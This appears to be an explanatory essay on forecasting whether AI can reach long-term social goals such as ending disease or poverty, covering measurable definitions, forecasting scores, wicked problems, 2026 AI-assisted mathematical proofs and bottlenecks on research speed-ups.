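# Forecasting whether AI can achieve long-term social goals

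## What is being forecast, and how to state a goal so that it can be checked

Many people who build and fund artificial intelligence (AI) predict that it will bring large social benefits within a few decades. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects it to help prevent or cure most diseases. Others expect it to end extreme poverty or improve human lives overall. These forecasts are often about 2050 or later, and their usual wording leaves unclear exactly what is being predicted, which has to be settled before anyone can assess them.

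One example comes from AI2050, a grant programme of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. It asks researchers to imagine that it is 2050 and AI "has turned out to be hugely beneficial to society", and then to say what happened. In his *Working List of Hard Problems in AI* (2023), James Manyika, who co-chairs the programme, turned the question into ten achievements to look back on from 2050. One is that AI has made "game-changing contributions" to at least one of humanity's greatest challenges. Examples include health, human wellbeing and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which are targets that governments set themselves for 2030. In this list, to "solve" a problem can mean to solve it outright, to "make dramatic advances on" it, or to stay well ahead of it as AI changes. Such a broad definition suits a programme that awards research grants, but it would make a forecast very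 hard to prove wrong, since a single good drug might count as success.

Claims of this sort involve three kinds of goal, some easier to check than others. A disease has ended when there are no more cases. Whether poverty has ended depends on where the poverty line is set, and whether wellbeing has risen depends on how people answer survey questions about their lives.

A goal can be feasible, probable or desirable, and these are separate questions, though people often argue about them as one. A goal is feasible if some course of action open to people would achieve it in the stated time. It is probable only if people are likely to take that course and succeed. Childhood vaccination shows the difference. The vaccines have existed for decades, yet coverage remains below target and gaps in immunity still lead to outbreaks, according to the World Health Organization's release *Global health gains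 face threat of reversal* (2026). Desirability is a separate question because a society could reach a goal and find that it had wanted something else. For example, it could lengthen people's lives and then find that it had wanted them to be healthy in the extra years too.

There are four steps from an AI system to a better life: AI capability, research result, use at scale, and change in people's lives. The AI has to be able to do the relevant work. Somebody has to turn that ability into a result, such as a drug that passes its trials. Then factories have to make the drug, clinics have to stock it, someone has to pay for it, and patients have to agree to take it. Fewer people die only after that. Each step can fail even if the one before it succeeded, and a lot of optimistic writing treats evidence about an early step as if it settled the last one. *Getting AI Right* (Manyika, 2022) took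 the success of AlphaFold, an AI program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a sign that AI could soon help with the hardest problems in health. That may be true, but a predicted protein shape is a research result, which still has to be used at scale and change people's lives.

Forecasters who take the later steps seriously tend to become more cautious. In summer 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts, together with superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) and members of the public. The survey, described in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered topics including deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. Many respondents doubted that drugs discovered by AI would do much to reduce these deaths in the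 near term, because weak health systems and poverty keep the death toll high. Several suggested that AI could instead lower it by reducing poverty.

### Measures of longer and better lives

Period life expectancy is the average number of years a newborn would live if a given year's death rates at every age stayed fixed. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* (2025) gives WHO's version of this definition. Statisticians calculate it by applying the year's death rates to an imaginary group of newborns, one age after another, and multiplying the chances of survival. No real person lives a whole life under one year's death rates. *Global, regional, and national trends in the morbidity gap and contributing diseases* (Hay, Nam and colleagues, 2026) puts the world figure at 71.9 years in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and 73.8 in 2023. The 2021 figure reflects the deaths of many people of all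 ages that year, and doesn't mean that babies born then will die two years younger than babies born in 2023. Similarly, a high figure for 2050 would be based on death rates in 2050, so it would reveal little about medicine in 2090.

The source matters too. *Public health round-up* (2026), in WHO's bulletin, gives WHO's own estimate of life expectancy for 2023 as 73.3 years. On the figures of Hay and colleagues, the world gained about 9.2 years between 1990 and 2023, so the half-year difference between the sources equals nearly two years of progress at that pace.

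Healthy life expectancy is life expectancy minus time in poor health, weighted by how severe the illness is. Hay and colleagues estimate it at 63.1 years for 2023, with an uncertainty range from 60.2 to 65.6. The gap between the two measures grew from 8.8 years in 1990 to 10.7 in 2023, and it widened in 203 of the 204 countries and territories they studied. Medicine has been better at postponing death than at preventing back pain, depression and hearing loss. A forecast that AI will add ten years to life is therefore ambiguous until the forecaster picks one of the two measures.

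The natural measure for claims about particular diseases is deaths by cause, but the data are poor. About 61 million people died in 2023, and countries reported a cause to WHO for only about 21 million of them. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) sets aside vague and poorly coded entries, which leaves about 12 million, a fifth of the total. Researchers estimate the causes of the other deaths with statistical models, and they can still see the broad pattern. Noncommunicable diseases, such as heart disease and cancer, accounted for 74% of deaths in 2023, up from 58% in 2000.

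Poverty and income need separate measures. The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3.00 a day, in 2021 prices adjusted for what money buys in each country. Until June 2025 it used $2.15 in 2017 prices, and the change added more than 100 million people to the count without making anyone poorer. Growth in real gross domestic product (GDP) is the yearly change in the value of everything an economy produces, after inflation. Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades, and emerging and developing ones grew by 4.4% in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. GDP growth doesn't measure who receives the money, so a poverty forecast also needs a forecast of how income will be distributed.

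The usual measure of wellbeing is the Cantril ladder. Interviewers for the Gallup World Poll ask people to picture a ladder on which 10 is the best possible life for them and 0 the worst, and to say where they stand. About 1,000 people answer in each country each year, and the published rankings average three years of answers (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026, *International evidence on happiness and social media*). In 2023–2025 Finland ranked first with 7.76 and Afghanistan last with 1.45. The world average, weighted by population, was 5.44 in 2025 and has barely changed in over a decade.

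Unlike these measures, the wellbeing-year, or WELLBY, is meant to weigh a longer life against a better one. One WELLBY is one point on a 0-to-10 scale of life satisfaction, for one person, for one year. *World Happiness Report 2025* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in comparing charities, the best of which came out hundreds of times more cost-effective than others. At today's world averages, a life of 73.8 years at 5.44 points comes to about 401 WELLBYs. Ten more years at the same level would add about 54, as would a rise of 0.74 points across the present lifespan. This arithmetic assumes that life at 0 on the scale is exactly as good as not being alive, which people can reasonably reject. If life at 2 is as good as not being alive, the ten extra years add only 34.

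### Some terms from forecasting

A base rate is how often something has happened in a set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. Choosing the reference class is a judgement, and often the most important one. Suppose somebody asks whether the world will meet a new global health target for 2040. About half of the 52 health indicators in the Sustainable Development Goals have numeric targets, and WHO finds that none of those is on track worldwide for 2030, which suggests a base rate close to zero. Regional targets suggest a higher rate, since WHO's South-East Asia Region is on track for its 2025 malaria milestone.

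A conditional forecast is a forecast of one thing assuming that another happens. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel written scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what would follow from each. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. The condition also needs a test, because someone in 2030 will have to decide which scenario came about.

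A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 80% of the events they give an 80% chance come true. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Luke Muehlhauser pointed out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, that anyone can look well calibrated by giving heads a 50% chance on tosses of a fair coin. He therefore wanted to see forecasts compared with a simple baseline, such as a straight-line extension of the past trend.

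The Brier score rewards calibration and informativeness together. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of five events, and four of them happen. Those four each score (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and the fifth scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, for an average of 0.16. A forecaster who said 95% every time would average 0.18, because the event that did not happen would score 0.90. One who said 50% every time would average 0.25. Statisticians call this type of scoring rule proper because forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they actually believe.

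### Why the wording decides everything

A forecast can't be scored unless people can agree on what happened. Muehlhauser looked at forecasts made between the 1960s and the 1980s, mostly about the year 2000, and found many that no one could score. Others gave figures, so their errors could be measured. A 1980 forecast put world population at 6.35 billion in 2000, up from 4.1 billion in 1975, and the real figure was about 6.1 billion. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the real figure was about 370.

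A 1964 forecast that by 2000 "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases will be available" is harder to check. Muehlhauser asks whether this meant a universal vaccine, the wide delivery of vaccines against several important diseases, or a single vaccine that works against several. If it meant wide delivery, the forecast was right about much of the world well before 2000, but if it meant a universal vaccine, it is still wrong in 2026. Other forecasts from that year were for "reliable" weather forecasts, with no stated level of accuracy, and a central data store with "wide access", which could mean thousands of people or billions. Current claims about AI and disease look much more like the immunization forecast than the one about population.

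A forecast can include a number and still be hard to check. Manyika cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's estimate that fully realised general AI would bring world GDP to $750 trillion, ten times its level at the time, but the estimate has no date. A forecast from 1980 gave both a number and a date, predicting that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. The researchers who tried to check it still had to guess, because it was unclear what counted as a city and their sources had no figures for exactly that year.

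The remedy is to name the source in advance, but that source may fail to confirm something that happened. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea launched one, but the official answer was no because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. Rethink Priorities, the research group behind the article, also describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would be selling cultured meat. By late 2021 the two sides needed an arbiter to decide what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant.

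*‘Operationalizable’ questions* recommends that people who write forecasting questions use a quick check from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, called the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the future could give a definite answer without asking what the question meant. The question "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test.

So does "AI ends cancer". To repair it, a forecaster has to choose a quantity, a place, a date, a threshold and a source, and each choice changes the odds. Deaths are closer to what people care about than diagnoses are. But a plain count of deaths would mislead, because the number of people over 60 is on course to double to 2.1 billion by 2050 and cancer mostly kills older people; the count could rise while everyone's own risk fell. An age-standardised death rate, which holds the mix of ages fixed, avoids this. As for place, a question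 about rich countries would mostly test the research, while a question about the world also tests whether the treatments reach people. World figures have to come from a source that fills the gaps in death registration. One candidate is the Global Burden of Disease study, whose researchers, in *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*, give estimates for every year from 1990 to 2023. Much of that is modelled, so someone who forecasts world cancer deaths is partly forecasting a model's output. "Ends", finally, cannot sensibly mean zero. A workable version might read:

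> Will the world's age-standardised death rate from all cancers combined be at least 80% lower in 2050 than in 2023, according to the first edition of the Global Burden of Disease study that gives figures for both years?

The study may no longer exist by then, so the question also needs a fallback, such as named judges. For a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus about a disputed form of nuclear energy, the writers appointed two people to decide, and a panel of three physicists in case the two disagreed.

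The 80% threshold is arbitrary. A fall of 79% would be a historic medical achievement but would still count as a no. It is better to ask forecasters about several thresholds, or for a distribution of outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for economic growth under rapid AI progress. The median expert expected advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, and gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would be 10% or more.

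Forecasters who answer a question about 2050 also get no feedback for 24 years. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues worked on a similar problem in *Conditional Trees*, which is about human extinction caused by AI. They interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters and drew out 75 questions whose answers would change the interviewees' minds about that outcome. For cancer, the four steps suggest where to look for such questions, for example in trial results in the early 2030s and later in the share of patients in poorer countries who receive the new treatments.

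### What "through AI" means

The repaired question about cancer does not mention AI, so a yes in 2050 would not show that AI was responsible. Doctors were bringing down cancer death rates in many countries long before modern AI. The median expert on the panel expected deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to fall by about a third between 2023 and 2050 even if AI progressed slowly.

Saying that something happened through AI means comparing the world with one that lacked the AI. For example, the effect of an AI advance on cancer deaths is the difference between the number of deaths with the advance and the number there would have been in an otherwise identical world without it. Only one of those worlds will exist, so nobody will ever be able to observe the difference.

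The experts' conditional forecasts imply about 1.1 million fewer deaths a year from the three infectious diseases if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. AI may not cause all of that difference, because worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ from those with slow progress in other ways too. They may be richer or more peaceful, for example.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in a peaceful world 1.2 million people a year die of these diseases if AI progress is slow and 0.8 million if it is rapid, and that in a world of conflict the figures are 2.0 and 1.6 million. Rapid progress then saves 0.4 million lives a year in either world. Suppose also that peace makes rapid progress more likely, so that 80% of the rapid worlds are peaceful but only 40% of the slow ones. A forecaster would then correctly expect 0.96 million deaths a year given rapid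 progress and 1.68 million given slow progress. The gap is 0.72 million, almost twice the true effect of AI, and the extra 0.32 million arises because the rapid worlds are more often peaceful. The gap can also understate AI's effect, for instance if governments push AI hardest when they are preparing for war.

The slow scenario still includes everything AI can already do and some further progress, so the gap leaves out whatever those contribute. The scenarios also describe AI only up to 2030, which gives a slow world twenty years to catch up before the deaths are counted. Both facts make the gap smaller than AI's whole contribution.

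A researcher could instead ask forecasters how many of these deaths AI would prevent if everything else about the world were held fixed. Most people have this question in mind, but the answers can never be given a Brier score, whereas a conditional forecast can at least be checked if its condition is met.

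## Telling hard but tractable problems from open ones

After specifying a goal's date, threshold and source, a forecaster still has to work out what is preventing the goal from being met. Some goals mainly need more money and labour. For others, nobody knows what to try, and sometimes people can't agree on what they want.

A hard but tractable problem has an agreed test of success and at least one known type of approach that could solve it, so the uncertainty is about how much effort, time and money a solution will take. A problem is open if nobody knows how to solve it, or if nobody knows whether a solution exists. A wicked problem is a social problem with no agreed formulation, no stopping point and no conclusive test of success.

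Authors draw these lines in different places. By these definitions, cheap fusion power is hard but tractable, because reactor designs exist and anyone could tell whether a fusion plant was selling electricity at a competitive price. In the essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt instead groups it with unproved mathematical conjectures, because nobody can estimate the effort it needs even to within a factor of ten. He contrasts it with giving every child a laptop, a huge job whose cost people could estimate fairly well. The AI2050 programme calls all ten items on its list "hard problems", whichever class they belong to.

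### What makes a problem wicked

The term "wicked" comes from Rittel and Webber (1973), whose *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* contrasted social problems with "tame" ones, such as solving an equation or finding a checkmate in five moves. They argued that a planner, unlike a chess player, does not know what the task is and cannot tell when it is done. These were two of their ten reasons for concluding that the search for a scientific basis for social policy "is bound to fail".

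Four of the properties of wicked problems concern how the problem is defined. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. To define poverty, a planner has to decide whether it comes from a weak economy, bad schooling or poor health, and each answer implies a remedy. Rival explanations also fit the same facts. Street crime might come from too few police, too many guns or too little opportunity, and the choice of explanation largely determines the policy. Every wicked problem can be seen as a symptom of another problem. Each is also essentially unique, so what worked in one city may fail in another that looks similar.

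Three more concern how anyone would know the problem was solved. There is no stopping rule, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Solutions are good or bad rather than true or false, and people judge them by their own interests and values. There is also no final test of a solution, because the consequences of a policy keep spreading for years and may come to outweigh its benefits.

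The last three are about taking action. Nobody can list all the possible solutions. Every attempt counts, because a city cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then cheaply remove it. Finally, the planner "has no right to be wrong", because planners answer to the people whose lives they change, whereas scientists are not blamed for proposing a hypothesis that turns out false.

Some of these criteria matter much more to a forecaster than others. If a problem has no test for a solution, nobody can score a forecast about it. People can still forecast a problem that is unique or whose mistakes are hard to undo, but they will have few comparable cases and will learn slowly. By some of the criteria, nearly every large undertaking is wicked. A vaccination campaign, for example, has consequences that spread for decades. Many later writers have therefore treated wickedness as a matter of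 degree, according to Hou, Li and Song's review of 800 publications.

### Sharpening a problem, and what it can cost

Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024), in *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, cite that review when they ask whether the AI2050 problems are wicked. They conclude that suitably realistic and precise versions of the problems are not. They separate the parts of a problem that depend on facts from those that depend on values, state the problem more exactly, and then check it against Rittel and Webber's criteria. City plumbing is clearly not wicked, because engineers understand it well and can design a near-optimal system. Urban mass transit is harder, since every choice of route helps some people and hurts others.

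Two of the AI2050 problems look tame enough by this test: overcoming the technical limits of current AI, and using AI to make "game-changing contributions" to humanity's greatest challenges. Both have conventional criteria of success, and people can test proposed solutions. Problems that directly involve values may still be wicked, and Leech and colleagues put aligning AI with human goals, widening participation, responsible deployment, geopolitics and governance in this group. For example, a technology that helps informed voters control their government is progress only to people who prefer democracy, while a ruling elite that wants to escape accountability would see progress in a better surveillance system.

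They conclude modestly that some or all of the problems might be solved, or at least be closer to a solution, by 2050. Two steps in the argument are weaker than they look. First, they write that problems largely about facts should have near-optimal solutions, "given agreement on a loss function", meaning a rule that turns several measures into a single score. Reaching that agreement is most of the difficulty. Engineers could find a nearly ideal transit network once a city had agreed how many minutes of commuting are worth one demolished house, but that tradeoff is what the city is arguing about. Second, the "game-changing contributions" item on Manyika's list is too broad, so calling it not wicked groups goals that have a clear test with goals that have none.

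A more basic objection is that a problem, once made more precise, may no longer match the goal people cared about. How much this matters depends on the goal. If malaria deaths fell by 90%, for example, probably no one who had wanted malaria gone would feel cheated.

Extreme poverty is a less clear case. Under the World Bank's definition, a government could end it by paying everyone who lives on less than $3.00 a day just enough to reach that line. That would be a major achievement, but most people who talk about ending poverty would still consider someone living on $3.01 a day poor. Getting everyone to the $3.00 line is a valuable part of what they want, and a forecaster can capture some of the rest by also asking about higher poverty lines.

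Life satisfaction is a worse measure, because a government might raise scores on the Cantril ladder by persuading its citizens to lower their idea of the "best possible life". Many people would consider that harmful.

One way to check a sharpened goal is to have people who disagree each write their own version and see whether the measures they choose would rise and fall together. Counts of malaria deaths, malaria cases and infected children would all fall if a good vaccine reached enough people, so it hardly matters which one the forecaster chooses. For good government, one person might measure press freedom and another public order, and a regime could improve one by damaging the other. The objection is therefore nearly decisive for good government, partly right about poverty, and weak for most diseases. Manyika's broad meaning of "solve" does the opposite of sharpening, keeping the whole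 goal but losing most of the ability to test whether it has been met.

### When a technical fix works

In the 1970s the economist Richard Nelson asked why a society that could put people on the Moon could not fix its poorest city districts. Nelson (2011) returned to the question in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, pointing out that over two centuries people have learned to prevent or cure many diseases that used to kill or cripple, but have made little progress in how they educate children.

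An earlier paper, Nelson's *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (2002), gives part of the explanation. It separates physical technologies, which resemble recipes or blueprints, from social technologies, which are ways of dividing and coordinating work. Know-how advances fastest where a strong applied science lets people test ideas cheaply before real use, as aircraft designers did in wind tunnels and chemical engineers do in pilot plants. It can also advance on weak science if people can spot a variation in practice, tell whether it is better, and copy it. All of this is difficult in teaching. According to the slides *The uneven evolution of human know how*, education is a technology "with a weak core", and results in such fields depend on skill and dedication, vary from case to case, and often suffer under tight routines.

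Nelson and the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz turned the puzzle into a practical guide in *Three Rules for Technological Fixes*, published in Nature in 2008. The phrase in the title goes back to the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who asked in 1966 how far people could get round social problems by turning them into technological ones. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* and Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, both set out the rules, which come to this:

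1. The technology itself must contain most of the cause and effect that links the problem to its solution.
2. People must be able to judge its effects by criteria that are fairly clear and uncontroversial.
3. Research is most likely to make a decisive difference when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Vaccines meet all three criteria. The vaccine itself contains nearly everything needed to prevent the disease, which is why vaccination succeeds even in an American health system that Sarewitz and Nelson called "notoriously dysfunctional". The effects are easy to see. The United States had almost 58,000 cases of polio in a single year in the early 1950s and none in 2000. Researchers also have an old core to build on, since people made the first vaccines more than two centuries ago through trial, error and folk wisdom, well before anyone understood immunity.

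Schooling does badly on each criterion. Whether a child learns to read depends on the teacher, the child and the home as well as on the textbook or computer. Parents and politicians disagree about what a good education is. No method of teaching reading has stayed dominant for long, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that methods had become more effective in a century. Many more people can read than a century ago, but mainly because many more go to school. An AI tutor might change this somewhat by putting more of the teaching into a product that works the same way everywhere, though the child would still have to want to use it.

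A technical fix also has a political advantage, because people can support it without giving up their different values. Parents, drug companies and school districts can all support vaccination for their own reasons. But if the aim is to change behaviour, a fix that makes the change unnecessary will look like a failure. Pielke gives the example of contraception, which some people see as a solution to unwanted pregnancy and others as a way of making immoral conduct easier.

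Vaccines are a poor guide to technology in general. Sarewitz's *The Vaccine Exception*, a 2021 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, calls them "an exception, not an exemplar". A country knows how to carry out the goal "Everyone should get a vaccination". People agree just as widely that "Everyone deserves a good education", but they disagree about what to do to achieve it. Even within the Covid-19 pandemic, the benefit of a mask depended on its material, its fit, the room and the distance between people, so research never settled the argument over masks as the vaccine trials did for vaccines.

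The rules are rough and apply mainly to the short and medium term. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) suggest using them as a screening step within a larger process of choosing technologies. When a problem doesn't meet the rules, Sarewitz and Nelson recommend presenting the research as a long-term exploration with a significant chance of failure. A forecast for 2050 leaves time for some of these explorations to succeed. Researchers worked on messenger RNA for decades before it became the core of the Covid-19 vaccines.

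### Putting a number on unknown difficulty

In an essay, Cotton-Barratt gives a rough way to estimate the chance that explorations of this kind succeed. He assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty, D, and that work on it achieves nothing until the total effort reaches D, when the problem is solved. If people are unsure of even the order of magnitude of D, a simple assumption is that D is log-uniform. Every doubling of effort within the plausible range then has the same chance of success, so going from 10 to 20 units of work is as promising as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

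Let x be the smallest plausible difficulty and M the largest. Before work starts, the chance that z units will be enough is ln(z/x)/ln(M/x). Suppose researchers then spend z units and fail. They have ruled out every difficulty below z, and what is left is log-uniform between z and M. The chance that they will succeed if they raise their total effort to z′ is therefore:

ln(z′/z) / ln(M/z)

For example, suppose researchers have spent 100 person-years on a problem without success, and solving it would take at most 1,000,000. Multiplying the total effort by ten gives a chance of success of ln(10)/ln(10,000), or 25%. If that fails too, the next tenfold increase has a 33% chance and the one after it 50%. The odds improve at each step, but the effort required grows faster, from 900 more person-years for the first step to 9,000 for the second.

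The answer is not very sensitive to the upper limit. If M were 100 times larger, the first step would still have a 17% chance. The answer depends much more on the assumption that a solution exists. For someone only 60% sure that one exists, the 25% falls to 15%, and after a failed tenfold effort their confidence that one exists should fall to about 53%.

The formula also assumes that all units of effort are alike, that researchers will recognise success when they have it, and that they have learned nothing from their work except that it has not yet succeeded. Cotton-Barratt points out that the last assumption is often false, because people can see that spending another $100 on fusion today will not solve the problem today. The log-uniform distribution also fails if part of the task is slow and predictable, because that part sets a minimum cost. The all-or-nothing threshold suits finding a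 vaccine much better than delivering it, since half the delivery money might protect roughly half the children.

Another option is a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. It can be set so that the first tenfold increase again has a 25% chance of success, as does every later one, however long the failures go on. A LessWrong commenter on *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked whether any set of solved problems follows this pattern. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a later essay, gives a little evidence for the general idea of constant returns to each doubling. It notes that mathematicians have proved a roughly constant percentage of conjectures each year while their number grew roughly exponentially.

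### The mathematics of 2026

In 2026 AI systems did a huge amount of new work on old mathematical problems. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which Riemann proposed in 1859. It sets a tight limit on how far the count of primes below a given number can differ from the standard estimate.

In August Anthropic announced that a research version of its AI model Claude had improved a bound on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis. The work took a day and a half, with Claude coordinating about 60 subagents, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On September 8 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had settled another famous question by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow,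 can break down. Quanta Magazine reported that a computer had checked the result in Lean, a language for verifying proofs line by line. By mid-October AI had proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) described how human experts had worked through the argument.

The full proof of the Riemann hypothesis came on November 20. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes a statement by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic: "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof." According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and Claude supplied a crucial suggestion late on. The proof was about 17 million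 lines of Lean code, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day.

Other famous problems were still open at the start of December, including P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

The absence of a known route is weak evidence that a solution is decades away, at least when effort is growing very fast. Scientific American described the state of the problem correctly in August, and the problem was solved three months later. The mixed results also fit Cotton-Barratt's formula, which implies that a thousandfold increase in effort would solve about three quarters of problems like the one in his worked example. The fit is loose, though, because nobody has measured how much the effort grew, and people do not choose problems for AI at random.

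Social goals lack several of the conditions that made this possible. Lean rejects failed proofs automatically, and they waste only computing time, so thousands of agents can keep trying. Testing a drug that fails can take years, and a failed school reform can harm a whole cohort of pupils. Mathematicians also agree on the goal. Yates explains that experts still had to confirm that the theorem in the code was really the Riemann hypothesis, but this took a day. With poverty or wellbeing, the hardest question may be whether the result is what people wanted.

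On the other hand, a solution does not always need an explanation. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The theorem is still true. Early vaccines also worked before anyone could say why. If AI finds a drug that nobody understands, a good trial can still show that it saves lives.

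Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects the success to spread. Axios quotes him as saying that many aspects of science are "a combination of engineering plus mathematics", and that within a year models could be "once-in-a-generation scientists" in key fields. This is plausible for the parts of science that consist of reasoning, but it leaves out the time experiments take, which may limit the speed of research however good the reasoning becomes.

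### Six goals compared

The table applies these distinctions to six goals. The ratings are judgements, and some depend heavily on how the goal is worded. Rittel and Webber used poverty as an example of a wicked problem, but ending extreme poverty, defined by a fixed income line, has an agreed test and known methods. Economic growth and cash payments have both lifted people over such lines. By contrast, progress on slowing ageing is hard to measure. Treatments have lengthened the lives of mice, but a trial that measured human lifespan would take decades, and researchers do not agree on a quicker measure.

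| Goal | Known route? | Agreed test? | Dependence on values | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A highly effective malaria vaccine | Yes: improve the partly effective vaccines already in use | Yes: cases and deaths in trials | Low | Hard but tractable |
| Preventing Alzheimer's disease | Partly: some drugs slow the early disease | Yes, but slow: new cases at each age | Low | Between open and tractable |
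| Slowing human ageing | Partly: some treatments work in animals | Disputed | Moderate: longer life or healthier life | Open |
| Ending extreme poverty | Yes: growth and cash payments | Yes, once people accept an income line | Moderate: where to set the line, and who pays | Hard but tractable at a fixed line; wicked if "poverty" stays undefined |
| Higher life satisfaction worldwide | Partly: some causes known, but the world average has barely moved | Partly: the Cantril ladder, if people accept it | High | Open if people accept the ladder; otherwise wicked |
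| Good government | None that people agree on | No | Very high | Wicked |

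## How much AI can speed up research, and what holds it back

Several of these goals depend on research results that nobody has yet, such as a drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease, so a forecaster has to estimate how much AI could speed up research. Some informed people expect a modest gain, while others expect a century of progress in ten years. They disagree mainly about how much the parts of research that AI can't do will slow the rest.

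### Amodei's limiting factors

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* uses the economic idea of marginal returns to think about intelligence. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it runs out of planes, the marginal returns to pilots are low because hiring more adds little. Amodei suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. He lists five factors that become limiting when intelligence is plentiful.

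Five things limit how much AI can speed up research. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't start until an earlier one has finished. The second is a lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and more intelligence might not help them much. The third is intrinsic complexity, since some systems are so chaotic that even a huge increase in computing power extends predictions only slightly. The fourth is constraints from humans, including the legal requirements for clinical trials and people's unwillingness to change their habits, and the fifth is physical law.

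Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back heavily at first, but most of them to loosen as AI finds ways around them, although physical laws will stay fixed. For example, AI might develop a cell-based test that replaces an experiment on live animals, help to build a bigger particle accelerator, or make clinical trials simpler and cheaper.

### A century of biology in a decade

His forecast starts from the arrival of what he calls powerful AI. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and could do anything a person can do remotely through a computer, including directing laboratory staff and robots. Millions of copies would run, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. The mathematical proofs of 2026 meet one part of this description.

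Amodei argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Most are ways of measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks a shortage of talent limits how often they happen, so a huge supply of brilliant AIs doing research could make them at least ten times as often. He also argues that many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers can pursue them at the same time. At ten times the usual rate, 5 to 10 years of research would produce 50 to 100 years of progress.

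The claim about talent matters most, and Amodei gives three reasons for it. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries could have come years earlier. For example, biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could edit genes. Successful projects are also often small and poorly funded.

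These arguments make it reasonable to think that more talent would help, but they don't establish a tenfold increase in major discoveries. People who make one big discovery also get better laboratories and students, which helps them make the next. A lack of tools, rather than ideas, may have caused part of the delay with CRISPR. Overall progress also depends on the rest of biology. If major discoveries account for half of all progress and come ten times as often, while the other half continues as before, overall progress becomes 5.5 times as fast. Amodei responds that everything else mostly follows from the major discoveries.

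Amodei argues that slow clinical trials don't rule out the forecast, since many take years because the drugs barely work. A cancer drug that adds a few months of life needs a huge trial to prove it, whereas the messenger RNA vaccines for Covid-19 won approval in nine months. His argument is good for treatments that act quickly, but a drug that prevents a disease of old age could work perfectly and still need years of testing, because people in the comparison group take years to fall ill. Amodei accepts this for ageing, where he says researchers need a reliable early measure.

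### The steps that AI cannot shorten

A simple formula shows why slow steps matter so much. Suppose the steps of a project have to follow one another. AI can shorten some of them, which take up a share *p* of the total time, by a factor of *s*. It can't shorten the others. Then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much faster a program runs with extra processors. Suppose a ten-year project has three years of reading, design and analysis and seven years of experiments. If AI does the first part 100 times faster, that part takes 11 days, but the project still takes just over seven years. The project finishes 1.42 times faster, and infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 1.43. To finish the project ten times faster, AI would have to provide the same 100-fold speed-up on steps that take up 91% of the original ten years.

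The formula assumes the steps are fixed, but Amodei is optimistic largely because he hopes AI will change them. If a new laboratory test replaced four of the seven years of experiments with a few weeks' work, the project would take about three years. Faster thinking alone could not shorten it that much, because the experiments would still take seven years.

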